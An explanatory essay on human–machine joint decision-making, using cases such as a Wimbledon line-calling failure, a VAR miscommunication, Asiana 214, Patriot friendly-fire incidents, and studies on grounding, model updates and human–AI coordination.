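People may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*) found no evidence that people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

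Their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find the same pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, and their work does not prove that officials follow advice selectively. If officials did, their *w* in the formula would fall when a wrong output fitted the stereotype and their *c* would fall when a correct output went against it, though an average over all cases could hide both effects.

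Even an official who could spot the machine's errors needs time to do so, and the delay can itself do harm. If a machine decides immediately and is right 90% of the time, while the official and machine together take half a minute and are right 92% of the time, waiting for the joint decision makes sense for a public tender but probably not for a cardiac arrest. In a tennis rally or a close encounter between aircraft, the joint decision would come too late to use.

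Where one of these conditions fails, a single decider will usually be more accurate than two. The choice between them depends on who is right more often when they disagree, and on how much harm each kind of error does. An organisation that learns the truth afterwards can find out who is right more often without estimating *a*, *c* or *w*. It can count how often an official's override of the machine replaced a wrong ruling with a right one, and how often it replaced a right ruling with a wrong one. If the second number is larger, the overrides are making the rulings less accurate, even if each one seemed careful at the time.

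## Miscommunication: silence, ambiguous messages and hidden states

An official has to know what a machine's ruling is before she can decide whether to follow it, and this can be hard to tell. If an umpire hears nothing after a ball lands, she needs to know whether the line-calling system called the ball in or stopped working. People also misunderstand one another, but they have habits for catching the mistakes, and most machines that make rulings have no equivalent.

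### How people establish common ground

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call these habits grounding, the process of adding to common ground. In their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents a message, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood it. Until that evidence arrives, the speaker can't tell whether the listener understood the message, heard it without understanding it, noticed only that someone spoke, or noticed nothing.

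The most obvious evidence of understanding is an acknowledgement, such as "yeah" or a nod. A relevant reply is usually better, because someone who answers a question sensibly has probably understood it. The most basic evidence is continued attention, which a speaker can often see in the listener's gaze. The absence of a complaint is weaker than any of these. Clark and Brennan point out that people who looked only for signs of trouble would often accept information with little justification.

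How much evidence people want that a message was understood depends on what they are doing. Few people would repeat gossip back, but customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the number the operator gave them more than 70% of the time, since a number with one wrong digit is useless.

Unlike a human partner, a machine that makes rulings usually doesn't acknowledge what the official has told it, state which question it is answering, or report its own condition. These omissions are often harmless, but they can cause three different faults.

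| Fault | What reaches the official | What she can't tell from it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Whether the machine has ruled or has stopped working | Wimbledon, 2025 |
| Ambiguous message | A message she hears perfectly | Which decision it confirms | Tottenham v Liverpool, 2023 |
| Hidden state | Behaviour that looks normal | Which mode or goal the machine is acting on | San Francisco, 2013 |

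### Silence at Wimbledon

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia played Sonay Kartal of Britain on Wimbledon's Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a backhand long. The electronic line-calling system's recorded voice did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play. According to BBC's *'Human error'*, he told the crowd that he would check whether the system was running, "because there was no audio call". After a telephone call, he announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered the players to replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, although Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

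The organisers first said that the system was off for that one point. They later found that its operators had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the server's side of the court for the whole game. The system missed three calls during it. Helwerth made the first two himself, and the third was on Kartal's backhand. Nobody had told Helwerth that the tracking was off, according to the club's statement in Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off* (2025).

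The system makes a sound only when a ball is out, so silence means "in". But the system is also silent when it is off. This is a silent failure, in which a machine stops working but appears to be operating normally. If the system called every ball, the umpire would notice at once when it stopped, but the constant calls would be tiresome over a three-hour match.

An umpire may still notice the fault when she judges a ball out and hears no call, but this conflict is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of a million balls land out, the tracking is off for one ball in 10,000, and the system makes no errors when it is working. The umpire mistakes one good ball in 1,000 for an out ball. The system will then miss 20 out balls, while the umpire will misjudge 800 good ones. When she judges a ball out and hears nothing, she is therefore wrong about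 98% of the time, and trusting the silence is the better choice.

That changes if the ball is so far out that she could hardly be mistaken. It also changes if the same thing happens twice, because a system that is off tends to stay off, while her own mistakes should be unrelated to each other. On these numbers, a second conflict on the next ball raises the chance of a fault from about 2% to about 86%. By the time of Kartal's backhand, Helwerth seems to have had both kinds of evidence. The former champion Pat Cash described the ball as "so far out", and Helwerth had already made two calls that the system should have made. But an umpire in a tight set has more to think about than whether the equipment is working.

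It is harder to explain why Helwerth didn't award Pavlyuchenkova the point. Under the rules, the umpire makes the call if the system doesn't, and the players replay the point only if the umpire can't tell whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he too had seen the ball out. She thought he was probably scared of such a big decision, and wondered aloud whether Kartal's nationality had played a part. The club said only that he consulted the review official and followed the established process. In Satish's *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, Kartal defended him and thought a replay was the fairest outcome.

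The silence suggests a more charitable explanation. Helwerth could not overrule a working system, so he first had to find out whether he had any authority over the line call. By the time a telephone call settled that, he would have had to rule from memory on a shot that decided the game, with no video replay to check. The backup rule works well if the umpire knows, as the ball lands, that the decision is theirs, but at Wimbledon Helwerth learned this only afterwards.

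The club later removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand and said the error could not happen again. That change removes the cause of the Centre Court failure, but a broken camera or loudspeaker could produce the same silence, and the club's statements mention no new signal to the umpire. Newer displays may not solve this problem either. India TV's *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology from 2026 season* reports plans for clearer "out" and "fault" indicators on the scoreboards. Dickson's (2026) *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls* reports that red lights on the net posts of two courts accompanied such calls at the 2026 US Open. The lights help anyone who can't hear the voice over the crowd, but a light that stays dark for a good ball will also stay dark when the tracking is off.

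Learned systems have a similar problem even when they are running properly. The cardiac-arrest model in Copenhagen missed 15% of arrests, so a screen without an alert could mean that the patient's heart was beating or that the model had missed an arrest. A status light could not show which was true, because the model's output is the same in both cases.

### "Check complete"

In this example of an ambiguous message, both partners were human. In September 2023, Luis Díaz scored for Liverpool at Tottenham in the Premier League, and the on-field officials disallowed the goal for offside. The VAR checked the images and saw that Díaz was clearly onside, but he had lost track of the on-field decision and thought the officials had given the goal. He told the referee "check complete", meaning that the goal was good, and the referee took this as confirmation of the offside. The goal stayed disallowed,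 and Liverpool lost 2–1. The Premier League's *PGMOL release VAR audio from Spurs v Liverpool* gives this account of the error from PGMOL, the referees' body.

The transcript in NBC Sports' *Premier League release audio recordings of VAR reviewing Luis Diaz goal* shows that the exchange seemed successful to both the VAR and the referee. The VAR added that everything was "fine, perfect", and the referee thanked him and praised the team's "good process". Both men had heard every word correctly, but the referee's acknowledgement would have fitted either meaning of the message.

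Adding "he's onside" to "check complete" would have exposed the error, because the referee had just disallowed the goal for offside and could not have heard those words as agreement. In the published transcript, nobody says "onside" until after the check is over. Reminding the VAR of the on-field decision at the end of the check could also have exposed the error. An assistant referee had mentioned early on that play was "coming back for the offside", but nobody repeated the decision until the replay operator told the VAR, seconds too late, that "the on-field decision was offside".

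In ordinary conversation, a listener's reply often reveals a misunderstanding while the speakers can still repair it. Here the response was the restart of play, which showed the people in the video room that the referee had understood the opposite of what the VAR meant, but also made it too late to correct the decision. PGMOL says that the VAR and his assistant considered stopping the game and concluded that the Laws of the Game did not permit it once play had restarted. The operator passed on a colleague's request to delay the game, and the VAR answered repeatedly that he couldn't do anything. The referee hears the people in the video room only when they address him, so he heard none of this, and nobody told the officials on the field about the misunderstanding during the match.

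PGMOL attributed the error to a lapse of concentration by the VAR. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the lapse would have done no damage if the message had included the outcome. PGMOL seems to have accepted this, since it promised a new communication protocol as well as a reminder not to sacrifice accuracy for speed.

A machine can easily produce the same kind of message. An air traffic tool that displays "no conflict" without naming the aircraft leaves the controller to assume that it checked the pair she had in mind. If she changed an aircraft's altitude after the tool began its check, the message may be correct only for the old altitude. Greater accuracy wouldn't prevent this misunderstanding, just as the VAR's correct reading of the image didn't prevent the earlier one.

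### A mode the crew had not noticed

Many machines have modes, settings that change how they respond to the same input. The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. According to the chapter, this requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same action differently in each one, so neither is the sole cause.

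Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in airline cockpits. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they argue that each extra mode gives the pilot another way to do the job but also requires the pilot to know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing. The title is the sort of question pilots ask when they describe losing track of the mode.

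On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had been too high on its approach and that the pilot flying had selected a mode for changing altitude. The autopilot was set to a higher altitude, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

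In that mode, pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, to a state in which it left the levers where they were. The pilot believed it would still maintain the chosen 137 knots. Speed fell to about 103 knots, and by the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, they were too low and slow to recover.

The autothrottle was following its fixed rules, and the instrument panel displayed its state as "HOLD". To understand that state, a pilot had to read the label and remember what it meant in that mode. A tired pilot could take "HOLD" to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed. The Safety Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, failing to watch their speed and reacting late. It also found that the system's complexity, which Boeing's manuals and the airline's training described inadequately, had made a mode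 error more likely.

Better labels could reduce such errors in a system with a known list of modes, but a language-model assistant may have no such list. Its next action depends on its instructions, the conversation so far and anything stored from earlier conversations. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) notes that earlier work studied grounding within a single interaction, with the whole history still available to the model. The paper examines whether an agreement survives when the system compresses the interaction into memory and retrieves it in a later session. If a dispatcher tells an assistant that a bridge is closed and the stored summary omits it, the assistant may later send an ambulance that way. The dispatcher would have good reason to think the assistant still had this information, because it had acknowledged her message.

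### Whether conversation solves the problem

Unlike the line-calling system, a system that uses ordinary language could repeat an instruction, name the decision it is confirming and say that its data are old. Early language models seldom did these things unprompted. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues, in which models were 77.5% less likely than people to include grounding acts and often assumed common ground instead of establishing it. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, because assistants increasingly ask questions before they answer. But recent experiments suggest that an assistant can sound like a partner who checks without making the joint work more reliable.

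Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, by then an older model. One partner, the helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces and typed descriptions of it. The other, the worker, used these to recreate the pattern from 24 pieces, many of them similar. People played either role. In half of the pairs, the helper also got a picture of the worker's progress.

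Pairs matched the target significantly more often when the helper could see the work. This agrees with older research on human pairs, for whom a view of the work is often more useful than a view of the partner's face. But human pairs without a shared view usually talk more to make up for it, and they get more efficient as they develop names for the pieces. Poelitz and colleagues found no significant difference in word count between the two conditions, and no significant improvement over four puzzles that reused the same pieces. With 40 participants and one model, the experiment could have missed modest effects, but it found no sign that these pairs used conversation to make up for the missing view.

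Asking clarifying questions is another possible remedy. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who asked an assistant for help with everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the limit was one week.

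| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong answers in which people named the error | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they read the assistant's answers less closely. They were also more likely to accept an error on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%, against 43% for errors elsewhere) and less likely to name it (23% against 37%). Many seem to have inferred that because the assistant had respected the preference they had just expressed, it had also got the rest of the topic right.

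Part of the effect is harmless, because the questions made the answers fit people's tastes better and left less to change. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten, the same rates would mean that people accept 135 more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones in every 1,000. For someone buying earbuds, the extra correct answers outweigh the errors. For an official, that depends on what the 13 errors do. Some of the correct answers that people sent back were also no loss, since many people wanted something different rather than suspecting a mistake.

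None of the participants had to decide within seconds. Under a short deadline, an official might rely even more on the feeling that the machine has understood her, but this experiment didn't test that. The danger is much the same as in "good process" at Tottenham, where a friendly exchange replaced checking the content.

### TeamBench's human pilot

In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when no member of a team has all the information. TeamBench is a set of software and data tasks, built mainly to test AI agents. A planner can read the full requirements but can't edit the files. An executor edits the files but sees only a short brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the result. In a pilot, 18 people completed 40 sessions, working alone, in teams of three, or as the verifier for two AI agents.

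The all-human teams completed 32 surveys about what had most affected their results, choosing up to three causes in each. They chose time pressure most often, in 17 surveys, followed by information missing across roles, in 14. Weak or late planning and unclear communication were each chosen in seven surveys, and missed verification in four.

These counts are suggestive but weak evidence. Kim and colleagues count only nine different people in the all-human teams, so some of them filled in several surveys. The designers also split the information between the roles on purpose, so it isn't surprising that people noticed the split. And people can't report errors they don't know about. All 11 human teams approved their own work, yet on average it passed only 60% of the automatic checks, so missed verification probably mattered more than its four ticks suggest.

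For people who worked with AI agents, the typical session lasted three minutes and contained two recorded actions. They approved the work in 16 of 17 sessions, although it passed every automatic check in only four. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not fully reproduce one of the checks. These sessions resemble the quick approval an official might give under pressure, but they don't prove that people check an AI partner's work less carefully than a human's, because the people with human partners worked on largely different tasks.

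### What talking costs

A drawback of more communication is that every question, answer and confirmation takes seconds the official needs to understand, compare and act. TeamBench gives some evidence of this. The median session took 26 minutes for a human team and 11 minutes for a person working alone. The people working alone also passed more of the checks, although the teams had harder tasks.

More output from the machine can also leave less time to discuss it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce a paper. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but could record what the team decided about the output in only six of them. The teams may have checked the output in other cases too, but all three complained of having more material than they could take in, and two admitted that they "plowed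 ahead instead of vetting". One team stopped using AI to design its experiment. The pilot had no comparison group without AI, so the deadline alone may have caused much of the trouble.

Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the total work both partners do, and stop once they have understood each other well enough for the purpose. They also note that waiting is disruptive in live conversation, so people tend to send quick, imperfect messages. An emergency makes both delays and misunderstandings more harmful, so no fixed amount of communication will always be right.

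The objection is convincing against open-ended conversation when time is short. A pilot ordered to climb can't discuss the order, and a dispatcher who is answering an assistant's questions listens less to the caller. The objection is much weaker against the messages that were missing in the three cases. Saying "He's onside" takes about a second. An indicator that the tracking is running requires no talking, though someone has to notice when it goes out. Closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it, usually takes only a few seconds.

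Even those seconds can be too long. In a tennis rally, there is no time to speak between the bounce and the next stroke, so the umpire needs to know the state of the system before the ball lands. At Tottenham, the players were waiting for the decision, and the officials had time for a sentence, which they used to congratulate one another.

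## Mismatched expectations of what the partner will do

Coordination can fail even when messages are clear, if one partner is wrong about what the other will do. The Boeing's crew over Überlingen understood their TCAS order, but obeying it was safe only if the Tupolev's crew obeyed theirs, which they did not.

An official needs to know what a machine can do, what it will do next, and what it leaves to her. A dispatcher may think an alert system can handle strong accents when it can't. She may expect it to stay quiet until she has finished a question, or assume it is checking the address when its designers left that to her. The National Academies committee judged that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI systems working alone unless the people can, among other things, understand and predict what the AI does.

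### Knowing where the machine fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a machine gets right and the cases it gets wrong. An official follows or overrides the machine according to where she thinks this boundary lies. Where she is mistaken, she relies on the machine too much or too little. She needs to know where the machine fails, but she doesn't need to know how it works.

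The researchers tested how people learn this with a game set on an assembly line. An assistant called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that always gave the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, because the game assigned defects at random. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as misjudging every small circle, and players could work out the pattern because they learned after each object whether they had been right.

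One player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before the 45th object. Across the experiment, players did better when a simple rule described Marvin's errors, and generally worse when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, but this may also have removed some who tried and never found the pattern.

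This was an easy case. Many learned systems have no error pattern that a person could describe, and few officials find out within seconds whether they were right.

### When an update moves the errors

An official who is used to one version of an AI system can do worse after an update, even if the new version is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a system is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts it for them.

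An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. A machine classifies 1,000 emergency calls, 800 on clear lines and 200 on bad ones. The dispatcher has learned that the machine does poorly on bad lines, so she decides those calls herself and gets 40 of the 200 wrong. She follows it on clear lines.

| Errors | Clear lines (800) | Bad lines (200) | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
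| Old machine alone | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Dispatcher with the old machine | 10 | 40 | 50 | 95% |
| New machine alone | 50 | 10 | 60 | 94% |
| Dispatcher with the new machine, same habits | 50 | 40 | 90 | 91% |
| Dispatcher who follows the new machine on every call | 50 | 10 | 60 | 94% |

The update improves the machine by four points but makes the pair four points worse. Once the dispatcher realises that the new machine handles bad lines well, she can follow it on every call, but the pair still makes ten more errors than before the update. She could recognise where the old machine was likely to fail because its errors came on bad lines, whereas the new machine's errors are scattered among calls that seem fine. To get back to 95%, she would have to find out which clear calls the new machine gets wrong.

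Bansal and colleagues tested this with the Marvin game. Players judged 150 objects, and after the 75th the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. In one version, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. In another version, the update also introduced new errors. Players earned more after the first kind of update, but after the second they earned less than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%.

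The payoffs in the game made that loss hard to avoid. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents an object when Marvin is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when Marvin is 85% accurate. Over the last 75 objects, the update therefore adds 15 cents, less than the 16 cents a player loses by accepting a single wrong answer. Earnings steadied again towards the end, so a longer game might have favoured the update. The result applies best to work in which errors do much more harm than correct decisions do good, as is the case for most officials in this field.

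The researchers measure the disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

*compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right*

Researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.40. A score of 0.40 means the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Most updates add less data than this, so these scores probably overstate how much compatibility a typical update loses.

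Developers can make an update less likely to surprise users by adding a penalty during training for errors on examples that the old version got right. In the experiments, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one made them less accurate. Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

### Models replaced every few months

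A control room that rents a general-purpose language model usually can't make that choice, because another company trains the model and decides when to replace it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect of such replacements on a task unlike emergency work, judging whether a document answers a search query. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right, which is a compatibility score of 0.72.

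Smaller updates did less damage. Llama 3.1 was wrong on 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right, and Llama 3 was wrong on 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 got right. These figures imply that Llama 3.1 got about 19% more judgements right overall, but a person who had relied on Llama 3 would still have found the newer version wrong in some cases where the older one had been right.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in seeing how an update has changed a system's reasoning. According to the paper, the difficulty is greatest for people who know the system well and are confident about it. The people an organisation trusts most to catch the system's errors may therefore be the least prepared for a new version.

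The paper also reports that the joint performance of the human and the machine drops after an update and eventually returns to its earlier level. This recovery helps less the longer it takes. If officials need four months to learn a model and the supplier replaces it every five, they spend most of their time working with a model they don't yet know. Keeping the old model avoids this, but its errors remain, and the supplier may stop offering it. Line-calling systems and TCAS have this problem much less often, because their rules change rarely and engineers can list the changes.

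### Coordination without prior practice

Even an official who knows what a machine is good at may not know what it will do next. After an update, or on the first shift with a new system, she has to coordinate with a partner she has never worked with. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination and often study it with Overcooked, a cooking game in which the players share a small kitchen. In the usual version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve it. Each player has to anticipate the other to do well, because they get in each other's way and sometimes fetch the same thing.

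Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the game to this research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Suppose the copies settle on always walking clockwise around the counter. They never collide with each other because they share the habit, but a person who walks the other way meets the agent head on, and its training hasn't prepared it for that.

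The self-play agents did very well with each other. Paired with a simple computer model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The same gap appeared with real people but was smaller, possibly because people also adapt to a strange partner, which makes up for part of what the agent lacks. The best agents gained most from adapting to what the human was doing.

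Later researchers therefore trained agents with many different partners. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh's *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that the habit learned through ordinary self-play suited only about half of the situations in which the players' habits mattered. People who played with the researchers' more widely trained agent in a ring-shaped kitchen scored slightly better than those who played with an expert human (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners during training, and its agent outscored the earlier methods when paired with agents that imitated human play.

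In May 2026, Sheng and Paleja argued in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that training with varied partners is not enough, since nobody can simulate every way people might play. They first trained five teams of agents, giving extra reward for actions that made a teammate more likely to respond usefully. They trained a second program to recognise which of the five teams a game in progress most resembled. They then trained the final agent, giving it a bonus whenever play became more like that of the higher-scoring teams. The agent is supposed to notice a promising pattern of cooperation and strengthen it.

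Thirty people tested the agent without speaking. Ten each played with one machine partner, and the other 20 played in pairs with a machine as the third player. Everyone played in three kitchens with the new agent and two earlier ones, MEP and GAMMA. In two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size, the new agent scored significantly higher than both earlier agents.

| Average team score | New agent | MEP | GAMMA |
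|---|---|---|---|
| One person, "Pipeline" kitchen | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people, "Forced Coordination" kitchen | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The other four combinations showed no significant difference, but with ten teams in each, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. The two significant gains are less certain than they look, because the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only within each kitchen. They did not test a self-play agent with people, so the study doesn't show how much worse one would have done. People who had both a human and a machine teammate trusted the human more.

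The game also moved on only when every player had chosen an action, so the machine couldn't win by speed alone, and the study measured prediction without a deadline. In a real emergency the machine doesn't wait, and a person who misjudges its next action may have no time to adapt. The ability to adapt may have softened the effect for people in the first Overcooked experiments.

### When each partner relies on the other's check

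Expectations about roles can fail even when both partners are competent and predictable. A person checks less carefully if she believes the machine has already checked, and a designer lets more errors through if he believes a person will catch them. Suppose one careful checker would catch 90% of errors. If two checkers each relax and catch only 60%, and their misses are unrelated, together they let through 16%, compared with 10% for the careful checker alone.

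Adding another person does not necessarily help catch an automated system's errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report and to follow a wrong instruction from it.

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the same structure. On 23 March, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that uses fixed rules to classify what its radar detects, and does not learn. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably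 failed, and the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The system's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have had. A definition this broad is reasonable if people then weed out the false matches, but the crew's training had left that to the software. They had learned to react quickly and to trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Their trust would have been reasonable if the definition had been narrow. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, had the crew held their fire.

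On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but the campaign involved about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missile attacks, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The task force recommended giving the operators more control.

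Mutual reliance was only one cause. With working identification equipment or better communications, the Tornado's crew might have survived even under the same division of roles. But the human check was there to catch such failures, and the operators could make that check in a minute only if they knew that it was their job and what a false alarm looked like.

### What the machine expects of the person

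A machine's expectations of people are the assumptions its designers built into it or the patterns it learned in training, and they can be as wrong as the official's. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of the game Overcooked that includes tomatoes. Onion soup is the efficient choice, so an agent trained with high-scoring partners has been trained only with partners who make it. When a player who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it because it has the wrong model of what the player wants, even though it has the rules right.

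For officials, a more common mistake is to assume that someone has read an alert because it appeared on the screen. A system that logs "controller informed" has recorded only that it displayed a message. The assumption becomes dangerous when the system acts on it, for example by not repeating the alert or not passing it to someone else.

Treating silence as consent is a similar mistake. At level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine carries out its decision unless the person vetoes it in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and that an official vetoes 95% of the wrong orders she reads. If she reads every order in time, two or three wrong ones get through. If she reads only 80% of them in time, she stops 38 wrong orders, and 12 get through. The machine carries out an order she hasn't read just as it does one she has read and approved. The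 longer she is busy, the more unread orders it carries out, so the protection weakens most in an emergency.

Designers can have the machine observe what its partner is doing instead of assuming it. Version 7.1 of TCAS does this when it reverses its orders because one aircraft is following the other up or down. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a robot start a dialogue when a person acts unexpectedly, so that both can correct their understanding of the task. That would suit a workshop better than a cockpit, because with 20 seconds left the machine should adjust to an unexpected action immediately and leave any explanation until later.

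### Whether experience corrects expectations

Some evidence suggests that partners can correct mismatched expectations by working together. Players learned Marvin's faults, and their earnings recovered after an update. But the task made learning easier, since they had 150 objects in a row, the faults followed a pattern simple enough to find, and they saw the answer after each object.

The results for longer acquaintance are more mixed. Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, followed 103 pairs of programming students through a month-long project. The researchers asked each student three times how much of their own work and their partner's involved AI. The share of pairs who substantially disagreed about which of them used AI more fell from 24% at the start to 14% at the end. Overall, 49% of pairs came to agree more closely, 26% did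 not change and 25% came to agree less. Students got no better at guessing which tasks their partner used AI for. The correlation between their guesses and the partner's own account went from 0.34 to 0.27.

Some of the pairs that did not change may have had little to correct. Still, these students had chosen their partners, mostly knew each other already, and met in person to program together. Pairs that disagreed more at the start tended to get lower final marks, though the disagreement may not have been the cause. Both partners were human, so the study did not directly test how people learn to predict a machine. It does show that people can work closely for a month and still hold a wrong expectation when nothing reveals the error.

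Officials often have fewer chances to learn. A long-haul pilot who gets a TCAS order about once every four years would need 180 years to get 45, roughly the number of objects one player needed to understand Marvin. This matters little with TCAS, because its rules are fixed and a pilot can learn them from a manual. Nobody can write an equally complete manual for a learned system, so people have to learn much of its error boundary by using it.

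Suppose a new model is wrong on one in 100 calls of a certain kind, and a dispatcher gets two such calls a week, or 52 in six months. The chance that the model gets all 52 right is 0.99^52, or about 59%. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, then more often than not she won't see it fail on such a call before it is replaced, and she will have learned only to trust it. Even if it does fail, she learns from the failure only if somebody tells her what happened to the patient.

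Practice can also build bad habits, because a crew that trains mainly on real threats gets better at firing quickly and has little reason to doubt the classification. Wang and colleagues found that research on human-agent teams has focused on assigning roles and developing the team, and much less on how teams improve over the long term, so there is little direct evidence of how years of work with one machine would affect a crew.

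An organisation would see more of the model's errors than one official would. A hundred dispatchers with the same calls would together see about 52 in six months, which might be enough to reveal a pattern. But each dispatcher would probably have seen none or one, and those who saw one would have no reason to think it was more than bad luck.

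## Who answers for a bad joint ruling

When an official fails to catch a machine's error and it does harm, the blame could fall on the official who let the ruling stand or on the people who assigned her to work with the machine. Courts and philosophers disagree about which is fair.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

People call someone responsible for a ruling if making it was her task, if she caused the outcome, or if she has to answer for it. Answering for a ruling can mean explaining it, paying compensation or accepting punishment. When one official decides alone, she is usually responsible in all these ways.

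Suppose a city's dispatch centre buys a machine-learning system that ranks emergency calls. A man describes his wife's stroke in a dialect that was rare in the training data, and the system ranks the call near the bottom. The dispatcher, whose job is to approve the rank, has ten seconds to object and doesn't, so the ambulance comes 40 minutes late. The low rank caused the delay, but so did the manager who bought the system without testing it on local callers. The system can't pay compensation or go to prison, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the delay.

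The dispatcher is the easiest person to name, because her approval is in the log. The centre could truthfully say that she "was responsible for the call", meaning it was her task, but the family would take this to mean that the delay was her fault. Similarly, statements about "human error", like those in tennis and football, name a cause without settling who should answer for it.

### The argument from the last word

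A common reason for giving a person the last word is to keep somebody accountable. If she can override the machine, the reasoning goes, she chose any output she lets stand and must answer for it. This works well for a public tender, where an official who has a month to read the bids and can reject the machine's selection has little excuse for signing a bad contract.

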